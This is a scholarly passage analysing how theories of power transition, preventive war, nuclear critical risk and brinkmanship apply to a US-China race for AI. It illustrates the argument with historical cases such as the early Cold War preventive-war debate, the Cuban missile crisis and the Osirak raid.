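### Power transition theory

In power transition theory, the danger of war comes from the rising state. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in the 1950s and later tested it with Jacek Kugler. In their account, the leading state arranges international politics to suit itself. When a second state becomes nearly as strong but its status and rewards lag behind its strength, it may fight to get what it thinks it deserves. Peace lasts while the leader is far ahead, because the challenger cannot win and the leader has little to gain from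 fighting.

Copeland argues that a rising state has reason to wait, because it grows stronger each year and can expect to win more later with fewer losses, whether it wants territory or prestige. He adds that in both world wars Germany attacked only after its leaders believed it was declining, and that declining powers also brought on seven earlier major wars.

The timing of the world wars also fits the theory poorly, because both began after Germany had overtaken Britain rather than while it was catching up. Germany was clearly ahead by 1913 and had a significant advantage in 1939. Organski and Kugler acknowledged this but argued that the alliances as a whole were still close to equal. Woosang Kim later confirmed statistically that major wars tend to happen when the two sides have nearly equal power, but only if their allies are counted.

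Germany fits both theories because it was a challenger that had overtaken Britain and a declining state that expected Russia to overtake it. As Copeland says, a rising state has good reason to wait if it expects to keep rising. But a state that has nearly caught up and then sees that its rise is about to end has a challenger's grievance and also a declining state's reason to act quickly.

In *Lost in transition*, the political scientists Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject the picture of international politics on which power transition theory depends. They find that hardly any state has been strong enough to run the international system in its own interest for long. One great power has rarely overtaken another, and when this happened it was usually peaceful. These transitions more often resulted from wars than caused them. When rising and dominant powers did fight, neither side was mainly trying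 to defend or revise the international order.

Some of this criticism also applies to Copeland. Washington Monthly (2016) summarises an argument from Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* that dominant powers have tried to bring rising ones into international society instead of attacking them. Rising states such as Prussia, Japan and the United States wanted to be accepted as great powers and enjoy the privileges of that status. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that dominant powers also find it hard to identify a challenger in time to act, partly because a rising state may be accommodating to avoid early hostility.

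### What would count as evidence

Copeland tests his theory mainly against government records. He needs to show that leaders expected a deep decline, could have had peace, and chose war or a dangerous crisis because of the decline. A major war started by a state that confidently expected to keep rising would be strong evidence against his theory.

Organski and Kugler compare countries' power using measures such as economic output. They expect major wars when a dissatisfied challenger is close to the leader in power, and peace when it is far behind. They can explain Britain's peaceful decline relative to the United States by saying that the Americans were satisfied with the existing order. But this explanation is convincing only if researchers can measure satisfaction before they know whether there was a war.

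Lebow and Valentino ask how often great powers overtake one another and how often wars follow. Copeland, by contrast, mostly studies wars and severe crises, so his cases are better evidence about who starts a major war than about how likely a declining state is to start one. Even if declining states started all the wars and crises he studies, most declining states might still have stayed at peace.

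### The theories applied to the United States and China

Either the leader or the laggard in AI could be the declining state. The United States leads in AI and can send its forces almost anywhere, but its leaders may fear that Chinese factories will out-produce American ones in ships, drones and missiles. In that case, it is the declining state despite its lead in AI. China trails in AI but has been rising in most other respects. It would be the declining state if its leaders came to believe that American AI would reverse that rise.

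The table shows which side would be more dangerous according to each theory, under four assumptions about what the two governments expect. The assumptions are not forecasts.

| Assumption | Declining state | Copeland's theory | Power transition theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing matters more than AI, and China keeps gaining | United States | United States | China, if it is dissatisfied |
| China also catches up in AI | United States | United States, with a stronger motive | China, and sooner |
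| American AI is about to reverse China's rise | China | China, if there are only two great powers | China while the two are close, then neither |
| Each government expects the other to gain | Each, in its own view | Either | China, if the two are close |

The theories disagree when China is expected to keep rising, and Copeland's is more logical in that case because China would gain by waiting. They agree about the case in which China has nearly caught up and then expects to fall behind because of American AI. Lebow and Valentino would not expect a power shift alone to cause war in any of the four cases.

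Copeland's answer for the third case depends on how many great powers there are. If only the United States and China count, China could attack even if it were the weaker of the two. If Russia, India and others also count, China would need a clear military lead, which it does not have, and his theory predicts that it would look for allies. The United States would then be the only state that might deliberately start a major war, since no other state has comparable military reach.

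Nuclear weapons make a deliberate major war a poor choice for either country. The wars between equals that Copeland cites were all fought long before these weapons existed, and the Cold War crises that he attributes to declining states stopped short of war. His argument about harder policies is therefore the more relevant part of his theory for an AI race. An American government that expected its country to decline might tighten a blockade or sabotage Chinese laboratories, and a Chinese one might pressure Taiwan, without either intending to start a nuclear war.

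The depth and inevitability of decline would also differ between the two countries. American industrial decline would be gradual, and American leaders might hope that AI and robots would reverse it. AI could make China decline much faster and more deeply, but Chinese leaders might hope to copy the technology, and they could count on a huge industrial base and a population about four times America's. In Copeland's terms, these give China a great deal of potential power, which should make a temporary lag in AI easier to accept.

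If AGI could do most of the work that people do, a large population would add less to a country's strength, while advanced chips and electricity would add more. China generates far more electricity than the United States, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, and Washington restricts their sale to China. Chinese leaders who thought they could never get enough chips might conclude that their country's decline was inevitable, much as Japanese leaders did when they faced an oil shortage in 1941.

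## How much nuclear risk a state would accept to avoid falling behind

Leaders who expect their country to decline have to decide how great a chance of nuclear war they would accept in responding. The highest chance they would accept, called their critical risk, depends largely on what they expect to happen if they don't act.

### Ellsberg's version

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist, gave the term "critical risk" a narrower meaning in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an American attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they valued peace at 100, a Soviet first strike at 40 and an American first strike at 0. Striking first would give them 40, while waiting would give them 100 if no attack came and 0 if one did. They would therefore prefer to strike once they put the chance of an American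 attack above 60 per cent. If American weapons were easier to destroy, a Soviet first strike might be worth 80, and the critical risk would drop to 20 per cent, so a false alarm might be enough to start a war.

Ellsberg used this reasoning to show that American missiles on unprotected sites in Europe could make war more likely. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would make an American first strike more devastating. If the value Soviet leaders placed on suffering such a strike fell from 0 to −50, their critical risk would fall from 60 to 40 per cent. Chinese leaders might react similarly to an American AI that seemed able to find their missiles.

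*Conflict among nations* (Snyder and Diesing, 1977) applied bargaining theory to international crises. Glenn Snyder used the term "critical risk" for the highest chance of the opponent standing firm that a government would accept before giving way. The concept has to change slightly for a preventive attack, because the attacker creates a danger that it could have avoided for the time being.

### Three governments compared

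Let nuclear war have a value of 0. Four other quantities then determine how much risk a state would accept:

- F is the value of not acting;
- B is the value of the outcome if the attack works;
- s is the chance that it works;
- k is what the attack costs in other ways, such as military losses and sanctions.

If the attack fails without causing a nuclear war, the state is back at F, less the costs. An attack that does not lead to nuclear war is therefore worth, on average,

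X = F + s(B − F) − k

If the attack has a chance q of causing nuclear war, it is worth (1 − q)X in all. The state attacks as long as this is more than F, so its critical risk is

q* = 1 − F/X

If X is no larger than F, the state would not attack even if there were no nuclear risk at all.

The three cases below use an invented scale on which an AI monopoly is worth 100 and parity 80. Being behind is worth 60 to a state that can still protect itself from its rival and 10 to one that cannot. The secure laggard and the desperate laggard consider the same attack, which has a 30 per cent chance of bringing parity, but they expect different outcomes if they do nothing. The leader already has a monopoly and expects to fall to parity unless it attacks.

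| State | F | B | s | Critical risk if k = 0 | Critical risk if k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure laggard | 60 | 80 | 0.3 | 9% | Does not attack |
| Leader protecting a monopoly | 80 | 100 | 0.5 | 11% | 2% |
| Laggard that fears for its survival | 10 | 80 | 0.3 | 68% | 57% |

If there are no other costs, X for the desperate laggard is 10 + 0.3 × 70 = 31, so the highest nuclear risk it would accept is 1 − 10/31, or 68 per cent. It accepts this much risk because it has little left to lose. Costs of 8 hardly change its decision, but they are enough to deter the secure laggard and nearly enough to deter the leader.

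The leader accepts slightly more risk than the secure laggard only because its attack is more likely to work. If both had an even chance of success, the laggard would accept a 14 per cent risk and the leader 11 per cent. Each would gain 20 points from a successful attack, but the leader would lose more in a nuclear war.

The state that is ahead can be desperate too. If it expected its rival to overtake it and leave it at the rival's mercy, F would be 10, and with no other drawbacks it would accept a nuclear risk of up to 82 per cent. A state's critical risk depends far more on what its leaders think falling behind would mean than on whether it is ahead now.

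The highest figures also assume that a government considers foreign domination almost as bad as nuclear destruction. It values life at its rival's mercy at 10, compared with 80 for parity and 0 for nuclear war. If it valued life at its rival's mercy at 40 instead, the desperate laggard's critical risk would fall from 68 to 23 per cent. Leaders who expect to keep a secure second strike have little reason to choose a value as low as 10, since a rival with better AI would still have to fear retaliation.

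The formula also assumes that holding back carries no nuclear risk. Suppose the secure laggard saw a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war even if it did nothing. Waiting would then be worth 0.95 × 60 = 57, and the laggard would accept a total risk of up to 1 − 57/66, or 14 per cent instead of 9. Governments that already expect a war may therefore take steps they would reject if they thought war unlikely.

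### Brinkmanship

A state with a high critical risk can use it to pressure a rival without attacking. But nuclear threats are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be disastrous for both sides. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists ways to make such a threat plausible, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never order a nuclear attack can still send warships into disputed waters, where a collision, a misread radar signal or a frightened officer might start a war. The longer the ships stay, the greater the danger to both countries. In this kind of contest, called brinkmanship, the government that can bear the danger longer gets its way.

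Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, compared such a crisis to an auction in which states bid with nuclear risk. The state willing to bid more wins, but both states run the risk that has built up by the time the loser gives way. Powell calls the highest risk a state would run to be sure of winning its resolve. A state's resolve is therefore its critical risk for an action that is certain to work and has no other drawbacks. On the scale above, it is 20 per cent for the leader, 25 per cent for the secure laggard and 88 per cent for the desperate one.

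States usually run much less risk than the maximum they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It thinks there is an even chance that its opponent's resolve is 10 per cent or less, so holding out longer would make victory more likely but not certain, and would also increase the danger. A critical risk of 68 per cent is therefore an upper limit, and a government might back down well before reaching it.

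Powell also found that a crisis will not begin if both governments know which of them is more determined. The less determined one concedes at the start, because otherwise it would run a risk and still lose. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more determined. AI makes such mistakes likely, because a government may not know how advanced its rival's secret projects are or how much its rival fears falling behind. The United States might see a threat to a few Chinese laboratories as a dispute over technology while Chinese leaders saw it as a matter of survival.

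This reasoning assumes that a war can start without a deliberate decision. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, notes that brinkmanship depends heavily on this assumption and recalls Trachtenberg's warning about abstract theories of nuclear strategy. If leaders keep firm control of their forces, sending warships creates little risk of unintended war. But a threat can work as long as leaders believe they might lose control of events, and Trachtenberg himself found that American officials believed this during the Cuban missile crisis.

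#### How much force to use

Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds military strength to the standard theory of brinkmanship, which leaves it out almost entirely. In the paper's model, a challenger can use more force to improve its chances on the battlefield, but this raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. If each additional unit of force adds a great deal of nuclear risk, large conflicts become less likely, but small ones become more likely. This suggests that in an AI race, sabotage and limited strikes are more likely than a large attack on a rival's AI industry.

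Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that nuclear danger can also make states use more force, because more force can end a war sooner and leave less time for it to turn nuclear. Suppose each month of fighting carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the two sides are evenly matched, the war might also have a 16 per cent chance each month of ending without nuclear use. The overall chance that it ends in nuclear war is then 1/(1 + 16), or about 6 per cent. If one side is much stronger, and this raises the monthly chance of ending without nuclear use to 44 per cent, the overall nuclear risk is 1/(1 + 44), or about 2 per cent.

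A leading state with much better AI-enabled forces might therefore think that a fast, overwhelming attack was safer than a cautious one. Drawing that conclusion from Schram's model would be dangerous, because in the model the two states are fighting over something that neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. A lagging state that expected to lose its independence within days might use nuclear weapons on purpose, partly because it was losing so quickly.

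### Whether a larger arsenal helps

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600. About 1,770 of the American warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases. China had been adding roughly 100 warheads a year, so the gap is probably smaller in late 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

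Scholars disagree about whether such an advantage helps in a crisis. Robert Jervis argued in 1979 that it does not, because each side can destroy the other however many extra warheads its opponent has. Even if an American first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 600 Chinese warheads, 30 would survive, enough to destroy many cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on AI risk. He said that in contests between nuclear powers, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power, so the side that cares more about the outcome has the advantage.

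Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that the balance of nuclear weapons affects a state's resolve. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, explains the reasoning behind this view, which is that a state with a favourable balance expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. If the leader protecting its monopoly in the worked case valued nuclear war at 40 instead of 0, because it expected to destroy most of its rival's weapons, its critical risk would rise from 11 to 20 per cent. Good missile defences could have the same effect. Powell concluded that unless such defences were extremely effective, they would probably increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because American leaders would press harder in a crisis.

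Kroenig studied 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional strength. But Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from non-nuclear states. Their later book found that nuclear-armed states are less successful at coercion than states without nuclear weapons, a finding Nina Tannenwald singled out as "stunning" in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-15* (2019).

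Both results can be right, because Kroenig asked which of two nuclear powers wins a crisis, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's demands more effective. Kroenig's question is closer to the case of the United States and China, but his 52 pairings are a small sample, and the states in them chose to enter the crises.

Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that superiority was associated with victory when the two arsenals were similar in size, but that the advantage shrank as the gap grew. Sukin argues this is because a state with far fewer weapons normally gives in before a crisis begins. If it resists, it probably thinks that giving in would threaten its existence, so it will accept a high risk of nuclear war. By this reasoning, the American advantage in warheads would be least useful against a China that saw an AGI monopoly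 as a threat to its survival.

Whether the weaker side had a chance to avoid the crisis also matters. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) examined every case of nuclear compellence since 1945. They argue that when two states enter a crisis that both could have avoided, they are well matched in commitment and capability, and nobody can predict the winner in advance. But if a threat takes the target by surprise, nuclear strength should influence the outcome, because the target had no chance to take that strength into account beforehand. A sudden American ultimatum over a secret Chinese AGI project would be such a crisis, so American nuclear strength might matter more than in a slowly developing dispute over chips.

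*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that the findings conflict because nuclear crises differ too much for one theory to fit them all. It describes four types, only one of which is brinkmanship. This is a sensible reason not to apply any average from past crises to an AI race. On this evidence, the United States has some reason to expect an advantage from its larger arsenal, but not enough to justify a risk it would otherwise refuse.

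### Why the weaker side may turn to nuclear threats

Suppose American drones and cyberattacks destroyed China's leading AI laboratories, and China could not do similar damage in return. Its leaders could accept the loss or make the conflict more dangerous. Lieber and Press observe in *Foreign Affairs* that many countries rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gave the example of Russia, which has an economy about a fifteenth the size of America's but can limit American pressure on issues it cares about enough by threatening steps that might lead to nuclear use.

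An attack can make the victim more willing to take risks. Before the attack, China might have been a secure laggard that expected to catch up, and with k = 8 it would not have acted at all. If its leaders concluded afterwards that the United States would soon have China at its mercy, they would accept a 57 per cent risk, like the leaders of the desperate laggard. An American government that judged the danger by China's earlier caution would seriously underestimate it.

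China is behind in AI, but it would have ways to respond besides nuclear threats. *Threading the Needle* (2025) cites the view of Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, that China could use its local conventional superiority to seize Taiwan. That option would make China less reliant on nuclear threats than Russia would be in a war with NATO.

*Threading the Needle* also gives reasons to doubt that nuclear threats would work for the victim of a limited attack. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival with conventional force if it has an effective operation that stays within certain limits, and if it could retaliate strongly against a nuclear strike. The victim must then either give way or escalate into a war it cannot win. In the Kargil War of 1999, for example, India drove Pakistani troops from mountain posts without crossing the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan withdrew.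 But only five of 13 demands backed by threats of this sort succeeded.

The United States certainly has a second-strike capability, but it might not be able to attack China's AI programme in a way that is both limited and effective. A strike on a few data centres would be limited but might delay the programme only briefly. Destroying the whole programme would require a large campaign deep inside China, near bases and communications that Chinese nuclear forces might also use. Chinese leaders could mistake such a campaign for an attempt to disarm them.

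A state that fears this kind of attack can prepare by spreading out its nuclear weapons early in a crisis and letting local commanders use them. *Threading the Needle* calls this an "asymmetric escalation" posture, which Pakistan had in its crises with India. The posture makes the attacker more cautious, but also raises the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

AI could make riskier nuclear postures more attractive to the weaker side. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, governments may fear losing a fast, AI-driven conventional war before they have time to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or authorize officers in advance to fire. According to the same article, states would be expected to take fewer such risks if they were confident that they could retaliate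 after a first strike.

China's growing nuclear arsenal has mixed effects. *Threading the Needle* quotes Abraham Denmark and Caitlin Talmadge, who see China moving into a "deeper condition of stalemate" with the United States. Greater confidence in its ability to retaliate gives China less reason to adopt a hair-trigger posture or to fear an American lead in AI. But that confidence also makes American nuclear threats less believable, which could encourage China to use conventional force against Taiwan.

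### Prospect theory

The worked cases assume that leaders judge a gamble by its average value. The experiments that Levy cited, in which people gambled to avoid a certain loss, point to a different account, prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now or feel entitled to, and they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

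The political scientist Rose McDermott applied the theory to President Carter's 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter was losing support at home and prestige abroad, and he chose a risky mission that might have restored both. It failed, and eight American servicemen died. The case fits the theory, but a president who simply thought the mission had a good chance of success might have made the same choice.

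Whether the laggard in an AI race faces a loss depends on its reference point, though it is usually assumed to face one and therefore to accept more risk. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people give losses about 2.25 times the weight of gains, and that the impact of either grows somewhat more slowly than its size. The table applies these estimates to the leader and the secure laggard, and counts no other losses. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, which would make them more cautious about a small chance of nuclear war.

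| State | What its leaders regard as normal | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Having a monopoly | 14% |
| Leader | Parity | 6% |
| Secure laggard | Parity | 11% |
| Secure laggard | Being behind | 5% |

A laggard that believes it is entitled to parity would accept more nuclear risk than a leader that sees its monopoly as temporary luck. The leader would accept more risk if it is used to its monopoly and the laggard is used to being behind.

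Both sides may also believe they face a loss. Levy has argued that people get used to gains faster than they get used to losses. American leaders could soon regard a new AI lead as normal, while Chinese leaders still compared their position with the earlier balance. Each government would then think it was defending what it already had and see the other as the aggressor. In the table, their critical risks would be 14 and 11 per cent, both higher than in the original calculation. Prospect theory is therefore a better reason to expect danger from both sides than to expect greater danger from the laggard.

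The theory is also hard to use for prediction. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values* (Carlson and Dacey, 2008) found that in models based on the theory, a very small change in how a challenger values the status quo can decide whether it makes a threat. Outsiders cannot measure that value so precisely. Historians can sometimes work out from private records what leaders regarded as normal, but in a crisis an intelligence agency would have to guess it from speeches and intercepted messages.

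## What nuclear-armed states did when rivals were gaining on them

The United States was the first nuclear-armed state to have a rival catch up. Preventive war should have looked attractive during its atomic monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, because the American advantage could only shrink and Soviet forces could do almost no damage to American territory.

### The American debate on preventive war, 1945 to 1954

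Some prominent people did argue for attacking. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the facilities of any non-allied country that began to make atomic weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists Winston Churchill and Bertrand Russell among those whose reasoning implied war while the American monopoly lasted. In 1948 Churchill, then out of office, wanted to threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

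Calls for preventive war grew louder after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if someone gave the order. President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast, calling it a weapon of dictators, and the air force suspended Anderson.

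In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), Marc Trachtenberg used declassified records to reconstruct the debate over preventive war. The title refers to an advantage that loses value every year. He found that officials took the idea of preventive war much more seriously than historians had assumed, and that interest in it extended beyond a few outspoken generals.

#### What American forces could have done

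The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 atomic bombs, none of them assembled, and about 30 aircraft able to drop them. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the bomber force's new commander, ordered it to simulate an attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

A committee of senior officers reported in May 1949 on a planned US atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or its army to lose the ability to overrun Western Europe.

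American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month, before Washington knew it was close.

In April 1950, *NSC 68*, a secret US National Security Council policy paper written mainly by Paul Nitze, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. The paper examined four courses of action, including war, which it rejected for military and moral reasons. An American atomic attack would probably not force the Kremlin to give in, and Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant. The paper instead recommended a rapid military build-up.

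The build-up made an attack far more feasible than it had been during the American nuclear monopoly. By 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and hundreds of bombers ready to deliver them, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 150 weapons and few aircraft that could reach American cities, even on one-way flights. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat.

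President Eisenhower rejected preventive war. In June he asked his commanders what the civilised world would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and a starving population. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war. By the end of the year, official policy ruled out preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

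#### Why they refused

*Historical Trends on Preemption* says moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason for American restraint. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler, which made war seem avoidable. Moral aversion could explain why restraint lasted through 1954, when the military objections were weaker. It cannot fully explain restraint before then, because an attack would also have failed to achieve its purpose.

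The United States had another way to stay safe. Its economy was much larger than the Soviet Union's, so it could expect to stay ahead for years by spending more. Copeland's theory predicts restraint in this situation. The theory of commitment problems is harder to test here. The Soviet arsenal grew fast, but an American attack would have had serious consequences from the start because the Soviet army could already retaliate by occupying Western Europe.

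Trachtenberg found that American leaders took more risks as their forces grew stronger. In late 1950, when the build-up had barely begun, they feared a general war and limited the fighting in Korea. In May 1953 they agreed that if they had to take stronger action there, they would attack China itself and use nuclear weapons. They were less bold right after losing their nuclear monopoly, when their decline was most obvious.

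The state that was behind also took risks. In June 1948, more than a year before he had a bomb, Stalin cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the creation of a West German state or drive the Western powers out of the city. The American atomic monopoly did not deter him from challenging the United States over something he cared about. But he chose a form of pressure he could stop, let Western supply aircraft through, and lifted the blockade after eleven months.

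### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. It had only about 20 to 40 missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The United States had more than 150 missiles of similar range, others on submarines, and well over a thousand bombers. In October 1961 an American official had publicly described this superiority, which ended Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's bluff that his country was ahead.

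Khrushchev decided the following spring to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba. He planned to install 40 launchers, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit American targets. An American spy plane photographed the sites in mid-October, before all the missiles had arrived. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and after six days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

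#### Fear of decline on both sides

Copeland attributes the Cuban missile crisis to fear of decline, which both governments had reason to feel. The United States was building hundreds of new missiles, so Khrushchev could expect the Soviet Union to fall further behind unless he found a quick remedy. Kennedy had an advantage that the weapons in Cuba would have eroded within weeks.

Others think that Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba, which is the reason he gave himself. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was running a campaign of sabotage against the island. Khrushchev also sent some 42,000 troops with nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which suited the defence of the island. But he wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would also have equalised the balance of power. Protecting Cuba alone would not have required so many missiles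 that could reach American cities, though Khrushchev may have thought that they would deter an invasion more reliably than troops.

Kennedy's motives are also disputed. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, while the military chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, and he learned of the missiles three weeks before congressional elections. In December he said they would have changed the balance of power politically, and that "appearances contribute to reality". This supports a modified version of Copeland's reading, in which Kennedy feared losing influence more than losing a war. A government ahead in AI might likewise accept risk to protect its reputation for being ahead, even if its military advisers saw no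 real change in either side's capabilities.

#### Who accepted more risk

Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles in Cuba only when they were ready, after the American elections. He was gambling that Kennedy would then accept them, so he did not choose the confrontation that followed. Kennedy was much more aware of the danger when he announced the blockade, since he was openly challenging a nuclear power. In this case the United States, which was ahead, knowingly took the larger risk, although the Soviet Union, which was behind, had created the situation.

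Both leaders then tried to reduce the danger. Khrushchev ordered his commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow, and most of the ships carrying military cargo turned back before reaching the blockade. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987 that the president had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose a public trade of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Kennedy might have accepted this embarrassing trade rather than order an air strike. If so, his critical risk was well below what the blockade alone suggests.

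The participants disagreed about how close they had come to war:

- Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war between one in three and even.
- McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the chance of a large nuclear exchange at up to one in 100.
- Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who had favoured an air strike, thought the nuclear risk was close to zero because American forces were so superior.

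Kennedy and Bundy were estimating different things, but their figures are still hard to reconcile. If the chance of war was one in three and the chance of a large nuclear exchange was one in 100, a war would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of leading to an exchange. That seems too low, because the war would probably have started with an American attack on troops who had nuclear weapons. American officials did not know that the troops had short-range nuclear warheads, so Dillon's confidence in particular rested on incomplete information.

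Fidel Castro, whose country was by far the weakest of the three, accepted the greatest risk. On the night of 26 October, expecting an invasion, he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if one came. Thirty years later he said he had known this would destroy Cuba. Much like the desperate laggard in the worked case, he expected to lose everything anyway. Khrushchev was behind too, but the Soviet Union would survive losing its missiles in Cuba, and he backed down.

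#### The larger shift that followed

After 1962 the Soviet Union closed the gap by building missiles at home. By about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. This was a much greater change than 40 launchers in Cuba, yet the United States neither attacked nor provoked a crisis to stop it.

The contrast between the Cuban missile crisis and the later Soviet build-up fits the argument that the speed of a rival's gains matters more than their final size. The missiles in Cuba would have been ready within weeks, while the later build-up took most of a decade and gave American leaders time to adjust their own forces. But the cases also differed in other ways. Khrushchev had deployed the missiles secretly, close to the American coast and despite a public American warning. Kennedy could also respond by blockading Cuba, whereas stopping production inside the Soviet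 Union would have required a war.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

American and Soviet officials each considered striking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but neither government did. Attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. For instance, the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's wartime programme, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor in the 1980s.

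Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested which conditions made such cases more likely. The main predictor was how threatening the potential attacker would find the other state's bomb, which they measured in three ways:

- whether the two states had recently fought each other;
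- whether the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic;
- whether the two states had very different foreign policy interests.

Past violent conflict had a strong and statistically significant effect. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the cases and measures were well chosen.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the study cannot show how much risk of nuclear retaliation an attacker would accept, a risk the United States and China would face in attacking each other. The data also combine attacks with plans that leaders considered and dropped, so fear of retaliation could still stop leaders from ordering a strike even if it has little effect on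 whether they discuss one.

In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon, but its commanders warned that a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people, many of them in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The administration negotiated instead. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

#### Osirak and Iraq

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 with eight bombers, all of which returned safely. Israel was the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, though it did not admit to having them. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, but Israel faced few other consequences.

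The raid's effect on Iraq's programme was mixed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. By one widely cited estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. But the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, after which inspectors dismantled the programme.

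In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Record (2004), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, saw the whole "war on terrorism" as really a war against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The invasion ended any chance of an Iraqi bomb under Saddam Hussein, but investigators found that Iraq had already ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed more than 4,000 American troops and far more Iraqis. North Korea was much closer to a bomb at the time and had just left the treaty that forbade it to build one, but the United States chose to invade Iraq, which was easier to defeat.

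#### Iran in 2025 and 2026

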